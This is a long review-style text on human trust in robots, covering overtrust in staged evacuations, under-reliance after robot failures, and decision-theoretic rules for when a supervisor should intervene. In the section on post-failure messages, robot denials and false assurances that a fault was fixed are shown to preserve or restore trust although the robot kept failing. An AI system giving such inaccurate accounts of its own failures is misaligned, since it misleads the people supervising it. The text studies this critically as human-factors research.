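Booth and colleagues (2017) put a robot outside the locked doors of a student dormitory and had it ask passers-by, who had not volunteered for a study, to let it in. According to Wagner, Robinette and Howard's summary, groups let it in about 70% of the time, and individuals about 80% of the time when it looked like a food delivery robot. Of the 15 participants who identified the robot as a possible bomb threat, 13 let it in.

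The students took a risk on what the robot might be carrying or might do once inside, but it had not failed at anything and they were not relying on it to do a task. The 13 are puzzling because they seem to have had the right suspicion and ignored it. If they thought of a bomb while at the door, overtrust is a poor explanation, since they didn't believe the robot was safe. They may have thought a bomb possible but very unlikely, or found it awkward to refuse. If the idea came to them only afterwards, it could not have affected what they did.

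### Over-reliance that grows with use

People in these experiments knew the robot for minutes, whereas *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) simulated four weeks. Its 110 participants imagined that they were on safari and had left their cat at home with a feeding robot. Each day, they chose between a safari trip with no way to phone home and a boring drive to another village, where they could check that the cat had been fed and call for emergency help if it hadn't. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed on three days in a row. The cat died if the participant had gone on safari on those days.

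Trust rose quickly and people checked less often as the number of successful feedings grew. Ullrich and colleagues also showed some participants a demonstration of the robot's skill or reports from other users, but participants largely ignored this information or were influenced by it only for a while. So a promotional video may shape someone's first impression of a household robot, but their own experience with it seems to matter much more after a few weeks.

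Some of the decline in checking was reasonable. After 21 successes in 21 attempts, a standard formula for estimating the chance of another success, (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2), gives 22/23, about 96%. But the consequences of a failure had not changed, so people could correctly judge the robot very reliable and still check too seldom. Under the rules of the experiment, checking every third day would have been enough to save the cat and left two days in three for safaris.

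Ullrich and colleagues treat use of the robot as a measure of trust, though they acknowledge that people may stop responding to a risk because they get used to it. Their scenario also makes it hard to separate trust from the temptation to go on safari, because every check meant giving up a day of it.

The feeding robot's users relaxed after seeing it succeed, but the Georgia Tech volunteers did not become more cautious after seeing the guide robot fail. People may learn more readily from a robot's successes than from its failures, but the feeding robot repeated one task for weeks, whereas the guide robot made one mistake and then faced a different task. To settle this, an experiment would need to give people equal amounts of good and bad experience with a robot on the same task.

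### What it takes to show overtrust

Robinette and colleagues describe their volunteers as overtrusting the robot, and Holbrook and colleagues measure overtrust by whether people follow. Both infer a belief from an action. For the inference to work, five things have to be true:

1. Participants noticed that the robot had failed.
2. The failure gave them good reason to doubt its directions in the emergency.
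3. They had a safer option and knew about it.
4. They believed the danger was real.
5. They followed because they expected the robot to be right.

If the first four are true, people relied on the robot too much. The fifth must also be true for overtrust to be the cause, and it is the hardest to establish.

### Did people have reason to doubt the robot?

Good evidence supports the first premise. Most of the Georgia Tech volunteers said they had recognised the robot's early mistake, and the UC Merced robot told participants it had made errors.

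The second premise is weaker. A robot that gets lost on the way to a conference room might still know where the fire exits are, particularly if the building's managers have programmed their locations into it. Robinette and colleagues write that participants seemed "willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" after it had failed at a related task (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*). The participants may have judged the robot separately as an usher and as an emergency guide, which Lee and See call functional specificity. But both jobs involve navigating the same building, so a mistake in one should lower confidence in the other.

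Seeing a robot fail may not lower people's trust in it enough to change what they do. Suppose a volunteer thinks at first that 90% of guide robots are sound and the rest are faulty. She expects a sound robot to go to the wrong room and drive in circles 5% of the time, and a faulty one to do so 60% of the time. In a fire, she expects a sound robot to point to a safe exit 98% of the time, and a faulty one 50% of the time.

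Before the robot gets lost, she should think its directions in a fire have a 93% chance of being right. Once she has seen it get lost, she should think there is a 57% chance that it is faulty, but its directions still have a 71% chance of being right. If she thinks her own route has only a 60% chance of being safe, she should follow the robot even though she believes it is probably faulty. Similarly, in one of the online maze studies that Wagner, Robinette and Howard describe, some participants no longer trusted the robot but used it again because they thought it was better than no guidance.

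This defence of the participants is strongest for the 26 people in the main Georgia Tech experiment, where smoke filled the hallway they had come in by and the robot was pointing to another exit. It is much weaker for the dark room, and weakest for the UC Merced study, where people could see others escaping through nearby exits. Defending the choice to follow the robot there would require assuming that the robot had information about a danger at those exits that the participant couldn't see.

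People may well have supposed that the robot had inside information. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, suggest that people might assume a robot has knowledge, and Wagner told Georgia Tech Research Institute that people seem to think robots "know more about the world than they really do". But a person who wrongly thinks the robot has inside information still overtrusts it, even if her reasons are understandable.

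### Did they know of a safer way out?

Many of the Georgia Tech volunteers didn't notice the exit sign and focused almost entirely on the robot. Wagner, Robinette and Howard treat this as a serious problem for their own interpretation. They define a trusting decision as a choice between two actions. One has an outcome that depends on what the robot does, and the other is safe from the robot's mistakes. The person must also prefer the results in a particular order:

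value if the robot proves right > value of not relying on it > value if the robot proves wrong

Someone who sees only one way to go isn't making this choice. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that people become passive in emergencies and accept most instructions, and they conclude that whether trust was involved at all is "open to debate".

The volunteers knew of one other way out, because they had come in by it shortly before. They might not have thought of it under pressure, but that would be a failure of memory or attention, which could happen even if they didn't think highly of the robot.

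The UC Merced participants had more help, because the robot had told them they could use any exit and they had practised exploring without its guidance. Everyone in the shutdown condition found a way to safety, so the exits and hiding places can't have been hard to spot. A moving robot may still draw people's eyes away from an exit they would otherwise have seen. The headsets can record where people look, so the researchers could check whether people who followed the robot saw the exits and rejected them or never looked at them.

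Participants' answers afterwards are weak evidence of whether they trusted the robot. Of the Georgia Tech volunteers, 81% indicated that following the robot meant they trusted it, but they seem to have inferred this from what they had done. Wagner, Robinette and Howard also asked people to judge short stories about trust. When a character had no control over the outcome, about a third of the answers still called it trust, so people sometimes use the word even when there is nothing to decide.

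### Did the danger seem real?

Several Georgia Tech volunteers dismissed the danger as part of the experiment. Others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel they were in immediate danger. Participants followed the robot whether or not they said the experiment had seemed realistic.

Whether someone who follows the robot because she thinks the smoke is harmless is overtrusting it depends on the definition. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard say that a person overtrusts a robot if she underestimates the chance that it will make a mistake, the loss that would follow, or both. By that definition she is overtrusting it, because she underestimates the loss. If overtrust means only overrating what a robot can do, she may not be, because she might have an accurate opinion of the robot and not care which door she uses. The distinction matters in practice because a robot that states its limits might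 correct her opinion of the robot but would not make her take the smoke seriously.

Nobody in the UC Merced study thought a gunman was in the laboratory, and the consent procedure had mentioned possible life-threatening emergencies. Still, everyone in the shutdown condition fled or hid, so they took the scene at least somewhat seriously. The team was planning to add suits that deliver electrical stimulation so that a simulated injury would hurt.

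There is some evidence that people behave similarly in virtual and physical evacuations. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical experiment in virtual reality, with a preregistered analysis plan. In both versions, a fire alarm sounded while each participant was reading, and a robot tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of a nearby, familiar one. Participants' choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot were very similar in the two settings. This makes it less likely that the headset distorted the results, but the comparison can't show what people would do in a real fire, because the physical emergency was also staged.

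### Obedience to the experimenter

Study volunteers often try to do what they think the researcher wants. This demand effect is the most obvious alternative explanation to overtrust, and Robinette and colleagues considered it. The Christian Science Monitor reports that their possible explanations included politeness and participants' belief that they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment.

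The Georgia Tech study is especially open to this objection. The researchers had asked volunteers to follow the robot at the start, and a volunteer could reasonably think the request still applied when the robot appeared again. One follow-up study counts against it, because the experimenter told people that the robot had broken down. Anyone looking to the experimenter for guidance should have been less inclined to follow the robot after that. But when people next saw the robot, its lights were on and its arms were pointing, so they may have assumed that somebody had fixed it.

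Participants might follow a robot just to please the researchers, so the UC Merced team had its robot tell people that they could roam and use any exit. This is a better answer to the objection than the shutdown condition, which doesn't really address it, because a participant who wanted to please the researchers would follow the robot when it asked her to and look after herself when it switched off.

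The difference between the two robots also suggests that people were not only obeying the experimenter. Both robots made the same request in the same study, so obedience alone should have given them about the same number of followers. A humanoid robot might seem more like the experimenter's deputy, but then its appearance would also be affecting people's behavior. Obedience could account for part of the 59%, but probably not all of it, because participants had heard that they were free to leave.

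The dormitory study avoids the objection because the passers-by had not agreed to take part and had no experimenter to please. It shows that people also do what a robot asks outside the laboratory, though holding a door takes much less effort than walking towards a fire.

Other experiments show people complying with robots for reasons that have little to do with the robot's competence. Wagner, Robinette and Howard cite a study by Salem and colleagues in which people carried out a robot's odd request despite its earlier errors. They also cite a study in which people threw books in the bin when a robot in the same room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over a video link. The robot had no more information about the books when it was in the room, so its presence must have influenced people for some other reason.

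### Authority, liking and responsibility

According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, the team guessed that the robot became an "authority figure" under the pressure of the emergency. It had an official-looking label, red lights and large pointing arms. Wagner argues that evacuation robots should be authoritative, because people are often slow to leave when an alarm goes off. A robot that people obey could save lives if it is right, so designers have a reason to build the same features that make its mistakes more dangerous.

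A robot's apparent authority can itself lead to overtrust. Someone may follow a labelled robot because she infers that the building's managers have tested it and given it a map. If they haven't, the label has led her to overrate the robot. Someone else may follow it because she does what officials tell her, whatever she thinks of their judgement. Both would behave the same way, but only the first overtrusts the robot. The label can't be essential, since the UC Merced researchers introduced their robot as a building tour guide and most people still followed it.

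Instructions from people can be just as wrong. During the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, announcements over the public address system told evacuees to return to their desks. Neither the Georgia Tech nor the UC Merced experiment had a human guide who got lost before the emergency, so they can't show whether people forgive a robot's mistakes more readily than a person's.

According to 홍, students who liked the UC Merced robot more were more likely to follow it into danger. The researchers suggest that severe stress narrows what people notice and consider, and strengthens their wish to stay close to others. A person might then stay with a friendly robot because she doesn't want to be alone, not because she thinks it knows the way. Participants also rated how intelligent the robot seemed, and the case for overtrust would be stronger if those ratings predicted following as strongly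 as liking did.

In another experiment by the laboratory, which Colin Holbrook leads, more than half of the participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay. Holbrook also studies whether people stop feeling responsible because the robot is "in charge", UC Merced reports. Ullrich and colleagues similarly suggest that a person in a dangerous situation may welcome sharing the blame with a robot. People who follow a robot for this reason could know that it might be wrong.

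The same laboratory found that about two-thirds of people changed their minds in simulated life-or-death decisions when a robot gave random advice that they knew might be wrong, according to UC Merced's *Study* (2024). A robot doesn't need to lead people physically to influence them this way, but doing so can matter in an evacuation. In an online experiment that Wagner describes, 75% of people followed a robot that led them all the way to an exit, but only 27% followed directions from a series of stationary robots. These figures are for cases where the robot had made no mistake and there was no crowd.

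Other people can weaken a robot's influence. When a crowd ran the other way, only 45% of people followed the robot leading them, even though it had made no mistake. However, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* that explanations made people more likely to follow a robot against the crowd. The Georgia Tech volunteers had no crowd to copy, which may be one reason all 26 in the main experiment followed the robot.

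### Would other people do the same?

Most or all of the participants at Georgia Tech and UC Merced were students, and the people who encountered the dormitory robot were mainly entering or leaving a student residence. Robinette and colleagues raised the possibility that young university students trust technology more than other people do. The paid internet workers in their online simulations were a somewhat more varied group, and they did respond to a robot's failure. That fits the possibility, but they were also at home in front of a screen, which could explain the difference equally well.

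Familiarity with the building may matter more than age. The Georgia Tech volunteers had followed a robot to a room and knew only one way back, and the UC Merced students were in virtual buildings they had never seen. A nurse who has worked on a ward for ten years knows where the stairs are and would probably notice at once that a robot was heading the wrong way. Her patients' visitors would be about as unfamiliar with the building as the students were.

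## Under-reliance: how failures change what people let a robot do

A nurse who sees the delivery robot get stuck at the lift on Monday might push it in herself for the rest of the week, although it would have boarded without help on most of those trips. This is under-reliance, the opposite of overtrust such as following a guide robot into a dark room. She probably won't report these needless interventions because each takes only a few minutes, but the robot doesn't save staff any work if they always push it.

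Many experiments show that people stop using a robot after it fails. This is under-reliance only if the robot would have succeeded the next time, and in some of these experiments it would not have.

### How far belief falls

One failure can lower trust more than one success raises it. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 students build a wall of foam bricks while a four-legged robot fetched the materials. Average trust, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 65.3 after the students read about the robot's capabilities and limits. It rose to 76.5 after a successful delivery and fell to 57.0 after a failed one.

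This asymmetry isn't necessarily a bias. Someone who already expects a robot to succeed learns little when it does and more when it doesn't.

How much a nurse should learn from a failure also depends on the difficulty of the task. Suppose she thinks that one cabinet in ten is faulty. In an empty corridor, she expects a sound cabinet to fail 1% of the time and a faulty one 20% of the time. At a crowded lift, she expects failure rates of 20% and 50%. The chance that the cabinet is faulty rises from 10% to 22% if it fails at the lift, and to 69% if it fails in the corridor. It is therefore reasonable to lose more confidence after a failure at an easy task, provided the task is easy for the robot. A glass door that any visitor can see may be hard for a robot's sensors to detect, and a nurse who doesn't know this will lose too much confidence in a robot that hits one.

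People may also judge a robot's reliability too soon. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual-reality study, found that participants formed judgements before they had enough evidence. A robot that succeeds nine times in ten still has a 41% chance of failing at least once in its first five attempts, so people will often see a good robot fail while they are still forming a first impression of it.

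Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when they would accept the same advice from a person. A common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect and so forgive their errors less readily. The evidence is mixed, and some studies find that people prefer an algorithm's advice. *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found that a human teammate's mistake reduced trust more sharply than a robot's did. People who stop relying on a robot after an error might therefore stop relying on a person just as quickly.

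### Early failures, late failures and switching control

Temporary faults are a good test of under-reliance, because people should resume using the robot once it works again. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, created such faults in a robot that people drove through a slalom course. Participants could let the robot steer itself or share control with it, and a second task made it hard to manage without the autonomous mode. That mode became unreliable early, midway or late in a run.

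The drops in reliability affected people's trust and also when and how often they switched modes. Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues later analyzed the same data in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* and counted 125 switches in runs with an early drop, 181 in runs with a drop in the middle and 94 in runs with a late one. Only 39 of the 400 switches followed a spoken warning that the robot had taken a wrong turn, so most were not direct reactions to an announced error.

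The evidence on when people react fastest is mixed. Kaniarasu and colleagues conclude from the switches that followed a warning that people took longer to recognise a drop near the start. But they also cite an earlier analysis in which people seem to have taken twice as long to leave autonomy after a drop in the middle as after an early one.

Among people who switched after a warning, those who had let more warnings accumulate trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more of the run in full autonomy (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people facing repeated failures can't tell the robot's errors from their own and settle for the easier way of driving. The second correlation may partly arise because the count of warnings reset at every switch, so people who stayed in autonomy longer had more time to build up a high count. In the 2012 experiment, people also tied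 their trust more closely to their own actions than to the robot's performance.

Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, measured trust during the run as well as at the end. They found that the usual end-of-run questionnaires masked the trust people lost when the robot failed early. The part of the experiment without displays of the robot's confidence had only 12 participants, according to *Designing Robots for Humans*, a set of slides by Yanco, one of the researchers.

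Simple counting would produce the same masking. Suppose a robot attempts 12 deliveries and fails three, and a nurse estimates its chance of success after each attempt as (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2).

| | Estimate after 3 deliveries | Estimate after 9 | Estimate after 12 | Average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three fail | 20% | 64% | 71% | 49% |
| Last three fail | 80% | 91% | 71% | 82% |

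Both robots end with the same estimate, but the nurse whose robot failed early has a lower opinion of it for most of the run. With her estimate at 20%, she would sensibly take over and so never see the nine successes.

Desai and colleagues report that people's trust in a robot shows inertia, meaning that it lags behind changes in the robot's performance. A supervisor may therefore keep overriding a robot for some time after an engineer has fixed it, and may also be slow to notice when it starts to fail.

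### What a robot can say after a failure

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, studied the choice between letting a robot work and driving it by hand. In their online simulation of a hospital, each of 16 people handled 60 deliveries of medicine. For each one, they either sent a robot off by itself or steered it to the patients' rooms, and they also had a counting task to do. The autonomous robot succeeded 75% of the time. After each failure, it gave one of four kinds of message:

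- a short explanation, such as that it had mixed up the room numbers
- a long explanation, such as that a smudge had confused its cameras and a staff member had since cleaned the lens
- an apology with a promise that the mistake would not happen again
- a denial, such as that the room information it received was wrong

Mangalindan and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model to infer people's trust, which can't be observed directly, from their choices. In the model, trust is either high or low. They estimated the probability that a person sends the robot alone, given the person's trust and whether the delivery is to one room or several. With high trust, the probability was 100% for one room and 91% for several. With low trust, it was 51% and 46%. The model also gives the probability that trust changes after each event.

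| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, then short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, then denial | 88% | 0% |
| Person drove the robot | 14% | 0% |

Denial did the most to preserve high trust. The long explanation was the message most likely to restore it, but a success by the robot restored it about twice as often. Recovery is still slow, because a person with low trust sends the robot alone only about half the time, and driving it herself doesn't restore her trust. Even if the robot never failed again, she would need about six deliveries to have an even chance of returning to high trust.

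The differences between messages are uncertain. If people had always sent the robot alone, it would have failed about 240 times, or 60 times per message. There were fewer failures than that, and the model further divides them by level of trust, so the gap between 10% and 4% may come down to one or two events. Every failure also came with a message, so the experiment can't show whether any message worked better than silence. It also can't show whether failing an easy delivery does more damage, because in the model the number of rooms affects people's choices but not how their trust changes.

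The scoring raises a more basic problem. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and driving the robot by hand always earned 30. At a 75% success rate, sending the robot alone earned an average of

0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points.

Driving the robot was worth 17.5 points more than sending it alone. To break even, the robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time. Driving took time and effort that didn't count towards the score, but the researchers had told people to maximise their score, and by that standard those who always sent the robot alone were relying on it too much. A message that restored their trust made their choices worse. The long explanations and the promises were also misleading, since the robots kept failing at the same rate. Mangalindan and colleagues warn designers against denials that deceive people, but the same warning should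 apply to false assurances that someone has fixed the fault.

In the brick-wall experiment, the robot responded to its failed delivery with a sad face, an apology and a request for a second chance. Trust rose from 57.0 to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. Ratings of the robot's warmth returned to the high 70s, but its competence ratings reached only the low 60s. That difference seems reasonable, because an apology is some evidence of warmth but very little evidence that the next delivery will succeed. Naderi and colleagues had no comparison group without an apology, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway.

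### Errors by an expressive robot

In an experiment by Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, fifty men talked with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, nodded and gestured, and for the others it spoke the same words without moving. In one task, each man chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper then argued for a different one. After two sessions without errors, Pepper began making social errors by interrupting, wandering off the subject and giving illogical reasons.

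An expressive robot's influence on men's decisions fell by more than half when it made errors, according to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*. Forehead sensors showed more activity in brain regions involved in reasoning about other minds when the expressive robot made errors, but not when the motionless one did. Levels of the hormone oxytocin in the men's saliva rose with both robots. Men with more oxytocin trusted the expressive robot less and followed its advice less often. The researchers suggest that the hormone, usually associated with bonding, was a sign of wariness.

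Accounts of the study differ on whether expressiveness made the loss of trust worse. George Mason University reports a steeper fall for the expressive robot. The researchers themselves, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), write in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that errors damaged trust and influence with either version, and that expressiveness changed how the brain handled the errors. The evidence that errors reduce trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that expressiveness makes the loss worse. In the main procedure, the errors always came last in a visit of about two and a half hours, so tiredness could have contributed. Topoglu and colleagues report small but consistent support from checks that varied the order.

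Pepper's arguments had become illogical, so the men who stopped listening weren't under-relying on it. They would have been under-relying only if they had kept ignoring Pepper after it started to make sense again. In the betting experiment with videos of a robot arm, people came to see the robot as reliable again once it succeeded, whatever kind of failure came before.

### Why people abandon one failing robot and follow another

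People who think poorly of a robot don't always refuse its requests. In the 2015 study *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues had 40 people meet a home robot that either worked properly or moved and spoke erratically. The robot then made odd requests, including that they pour orange juice on a plant. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy but complied with it about as often. In all, 27 of the 40 poured the juice. Their willingness depended more on what the robot asked for than on how well it had worked, and partly on whether they could undo the result.

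Pouring juice on the plant required no skill from the robot, so its poor navigation gave people little reason to refuse. The better reasons were that the request was strange, equally so from either robot, and that the plant belonged to someone else.

A failure had more effect in the online maze experiments reported in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017). Participants chose whether to use a guide robot, went through a maze, and then chose again for a second maze. The robot led them straight to the exit, took a long route, or stopped somewhere with no exit in sight. In one experiment, people could earn a dollar in each maze, but the amount began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. In the other, they had 60 seconds to "survive" an emergency. The table covers people who used the robot in the first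 maze.

| In the second maze | Robot had guided well | Robot had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Money: used it again | 83% | 70% |
| Money: said they trusted it | 80% | 40% |
| Emergency: used it again | 97% | about 50% |
| Emergency: said they trusted it | 90% | about 35% |

When money was at stake, many people used a robot they did not trust, often out of curiosity. Only about half the participants ranked money as their main motive. In the emergency, use fell much further after a failure. The two kinds of failure had about the same effect.

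People who stopped using the robot after it failed made the right choice, because it always performed in the second maze as it had in the first, but they couldn't have known that. The clearer cases of under-reliance involved no failure. With money at stake, five of the 30 people whose robot had guided them well continued without it, mostly because they wanted to try the maze themselves. Before anyone had seen the robot perform, 15% refused it in the money experiment and 30% in the emergency experiment, where many were unwilling to trust a machine with their survival.

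About half of the people in the simulated emergency abandoned the failed robot, but at Georgia Tech, everyone who had seen the guide robot get lost still followed it through the smoke. Robinette and colleagues say it is hard to know which setting is closer to a real emergency. Running the emergency on a screen can't fully explain the difference, because most people in UC Merced's virtual buildings also followed a robot that had gone wrong.

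People in the mazes chose on a screen whether they wanted the robot, and read there that about half of those who went without it survived. At Georgia Tech, by contrast, people had to think of another route themselves.

The studies also applied time pressure at different points. In the maze, the countdown started after people had made their choice, so they could consider the robot's record before choosing. At Georgia Tech and UC Merced, people had to decide with the emergency already under way, so hurry could explain why they followed whatever guidance they were given.

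The first failure also had worse consequences in the maze, where it used up the person's bonus or "killed" her in the same task she was about to repeat. A robot that gets lost on the way to a conference room wastes only a minute of a volunteer's time. Some of the people who were "killed" in the maze were upset with the robot, and almost all vowed to survive the second round. No experiment has varied the severity of the failure, the available alternatives and the time pressure separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

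A nurse using a robotic delivery cabinet is more like the person in the maze than a visitor in a fire. She knows she can push the cabinet, she usually has a moment to decide, and she has to explain late samples. She is therefore more likely than the visitor to give up on a robot after it fails.

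## Deciding when to intervene

A nurse who sees the delivery cabinet roll up to the lift has to decide whether to go and help. Her decision should depend on how likely the robot is to fail, how bad a failure would be, and how much effort it takes to walk over. Decision theory combines these three factors in one rule, so we can work out when a mistaken belief about the robot leads to a mistaken action.

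### When stepping in is worth the cost

The rule needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that the robot fails if left alone
- L, the loss if it fails
- C, the cost of stepping in
- q, the chance that stepping in prevents a failure

If the nurse leaves the robot alone, her expected loss is pL. If she steps in, she pays C for certain, and the robot still fails with probability p(1 − q). Stepping in is therefore better when

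C + p(1 − q)L < pL,

which simplifies to

p > C/(qL).

Suppose a failure delays the samples by 30 minutes, helping takes the nurse three minutes, and help works nine times in ten. If a minute of her time matters as much as a minute's delay, she should help when the chance of failure is above 3/(0.9 × 30), or about 11%. It can be worth helping even when the robot will probably manage, because the delay from a failure is ten times as long as the time it takes to help.

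*Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses expected value to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures, a choice related to deciding when to intervene. The comparison accounts for how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how serious those errors are, and how common failures are.

Let this cabinet fail on 2% of corridor legs and 25% of lift rides. The table gives the total cost in minutes.

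| | Never stepping in | Always stepping in |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lift rides | 750 | 375 |
| 100 corridor legs | 60 | 306 |

If nobody helps at the lifts, the 25 failures take 750 minutes. If the nurse always helps, she spends 300 minutes helping and the 2.5 failures that still happen take another 75, for a total of 375. She should therefore help at every lift, although 75 of her 100 interventions will be needless. A needless intervention isn't necessarily a mistake, since she can't know beforehand which rides will fail.

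The threshold for intervening depends on the circumstances. If the nurse is changing a dressing and leaving the patient would be as bad as losing ten minutes, the threshold rises to 37%, and she should let the robot try the lift on its own. A visitor who doesn't know how to get the cabinet into a lift, and whose help works only three times in ten, has a threshold of 33% and should also leave it alone, and neither of them is overtrusting the robot by doing so.

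### Beliefs that lead to the wrong action

The nurse can act only on her estimate of p. If she thinks the robot fails 5% of the time everywhere, she never steps in. That is right in the corridors, but at the lifts she misses all 25 failures in 100 rides and loses 375 more minutes than necessary. If she thinks it fails 15% of the time everywhere, she always steps in. That is right at the lifts, but in the corridors she makes 98 needless interventions per 100 legs and wastes 246 minutes.

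No single figure can guide a nurse correctly in both corridors and lifts, because it must be either above or below 11%. With four corridor legs to every lift ride, as before, even the true average is only 6.6%, so a nurse who knows only this number will never help at a lift.

Someone with separate estimates for corridors and lifts can decide correctly in both places, even if the estimates aren't very accurate. The porter in the earlier example put the chance of failure at 8% in corridors and 13% at lifts. Both figures are well off for this cabinet, but they fall on the correct sides of the threshold, so he makes the same decisions as someone who knows the real rates. If helping takes six minutes, however, the threshold rises to 22%. The porter then leaves the robot alone at the lifts, even though its real failure rate there, 25%, still justifies helping.

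### Telling failing runs from successful ones

So far the nurse has decided by place alone, but she can often see how a particular run is going. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates her sensitivity from her response criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well she can tell failing runs from successful ones. The response criterion is how strong the evidence must be before she steps in. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out the basic version of the theory.

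Suppose she judges each approach to the lift by how hesitant the robot looks. Hesitancy follows a bell curve for both failing and successful runs, but the average is higher for failing runs. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and watching the robot doesn't help her tell which runs will fail. The table shows three nurses who each watch 100 lift rides.

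| | Failures she acts on (of 25) | Needless interventions (of 75) | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1, steps in readily | 23 | 51 | 346 |
| d′ = 1, steps in reluctantly | 17 | 23 | 406 |
| d′ = 2, steps in readily | 23 | 23 | 260 |

The reluctant nurse avoids 28 needless interventions but misses six more failures, so her reluctance does more harm than good. Only better sensitivity reduces needless interventions without increasing missed ones. To distinguish between these nurses, a study needs to record what people did in both failing and successful runs, not just count interventions.

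The best criterion follows from the cost rule. The nurse should step in when what she sees is at least

((1 − p)/p) × C/(qL − C)

times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one. At the lifts this comes to 0.375, so she should help even if the robot looks rather more like one that will succeed. In the corridors it comes to about 6, so she should wait for a sign that is six times as common in failing runs.

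A standing disclosure, such as a leaflet giving the failure rate at lifts, can therefore change her criterion, but it can't help her tell which of two lift rides will fail. Because it does help her choose between a lift and a corridor, her sensitivity will appear to have improved if a researcher pools data from all the legs.

A run-time signal can improve sensitivity at the lift if it comes on more often when the robot is about to fail. If a warning light comes on in 80% of failing rides and 10% of successful ones, the chance of failure is 73% with the light on and 7% with it off. If a nurse helps only when the light is on, about 293 minutes are lost per 100 rides, compared with 375 if she helps every time, and she doesn't have to watch the robot. If she does watch it, she should use two criteria, requiring less evidence of her own when the light is on, as *Quantifying Retrospective Human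 Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains for alerts in general.

In theory, a person who uses such a signal well can't do worse than she would alone. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) puts the combined sensitivity of a person and an automated detector between the higher of their separate sensitivities, d′₁ and d′₂, and √(d′₁² + d′₂²). For a nurse with a d′ of 1 and this light, which has a d′ of about 2.1, the upper limit is about 2.3.

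Real people can fall short of this. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 adults look for mines in sonar images with a decision aid that marked suspicious objects. The aid was right 83% of the time and was set to give false alarms on either 12% or 24% of the images without a mine. The researchers told half the participants which. Uninformed people reported mines more readily when the aid gave more false alarms, whereas informed people were about as ready to report them at either rate. Sensitivity was the same in both groups. At the higher false-alarm rate, sensitivity was lower than when people worked without the aid later in the session.

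This matches the prediction that a general statement about errors affects the criterion but not sensitivity. However, the statement here was about an aid's false alarms, and nobody had to supervise a moving machine.

### The last useful moment

The cost rule assumes the nurse must intervene now or not at all, but she can usually wait and see. Waiting is useful until the last moment she can start to act and still prevent the failure. If the lift doors stay open for 20 seconds and she needs eight seconds to react, cross the corridor and push the cabinet in, that moment comes 12 seconds after they open.

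Suppose that when the doors open, a robot has a 25% chance of failing. A robot that will succeed starts moving within five seconds half the time and within ten seconds 90% of the time, while one that will fail never moves. If the robot is still motionless after five seconds, the chance of failure has risen to 40%, and after ten seconds, to 77%.

A nurse who waits ten seconds before helping will step in on about 33 rides in 100. The total time lost falls from 375 minutes to about 173, plus 17 minutes spent watching. So she does better to wait, even though the chance of failure is above her threshold from the start. If she waits 13 seconds, however, the doors close before she gets there and the time lost rises to at least 750 minutes.

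In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) formally model the decision to intervene when a robot might hit an obstacle. They calculate a "safe set" of every position and heading from which the robot can still be guaranteed to avoid the obstacle. The edge of the set is the robot's last chance to turn. In their model, a supervisor imagines her own version of the set, based on how sharply she thinks the robot can turn. She adds a safety margin and intervenes when the robot reaches the edge of her set. If she underestimates how sharply the robot can turn, she will interrupt it when it was just about to turn by itself.

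About a dozen people took part in a test of the model with simulated robots. They first watched a robot drive towards an obstacle and chose when to intervene. In 397 of 440 cases, they intervened while the robot could still have turned away. They then supervised teams of robots that each had a 20% chance of failing to detect an obstacle. Removing an obstacle lost them half as many points as a crash, so if removal always worked, it was worthwhile only when a crash was more than 50% likely. At the initial 20%, it was better to leave the robot alone, and people had to work out from its movements whether it had detected the obstacle.

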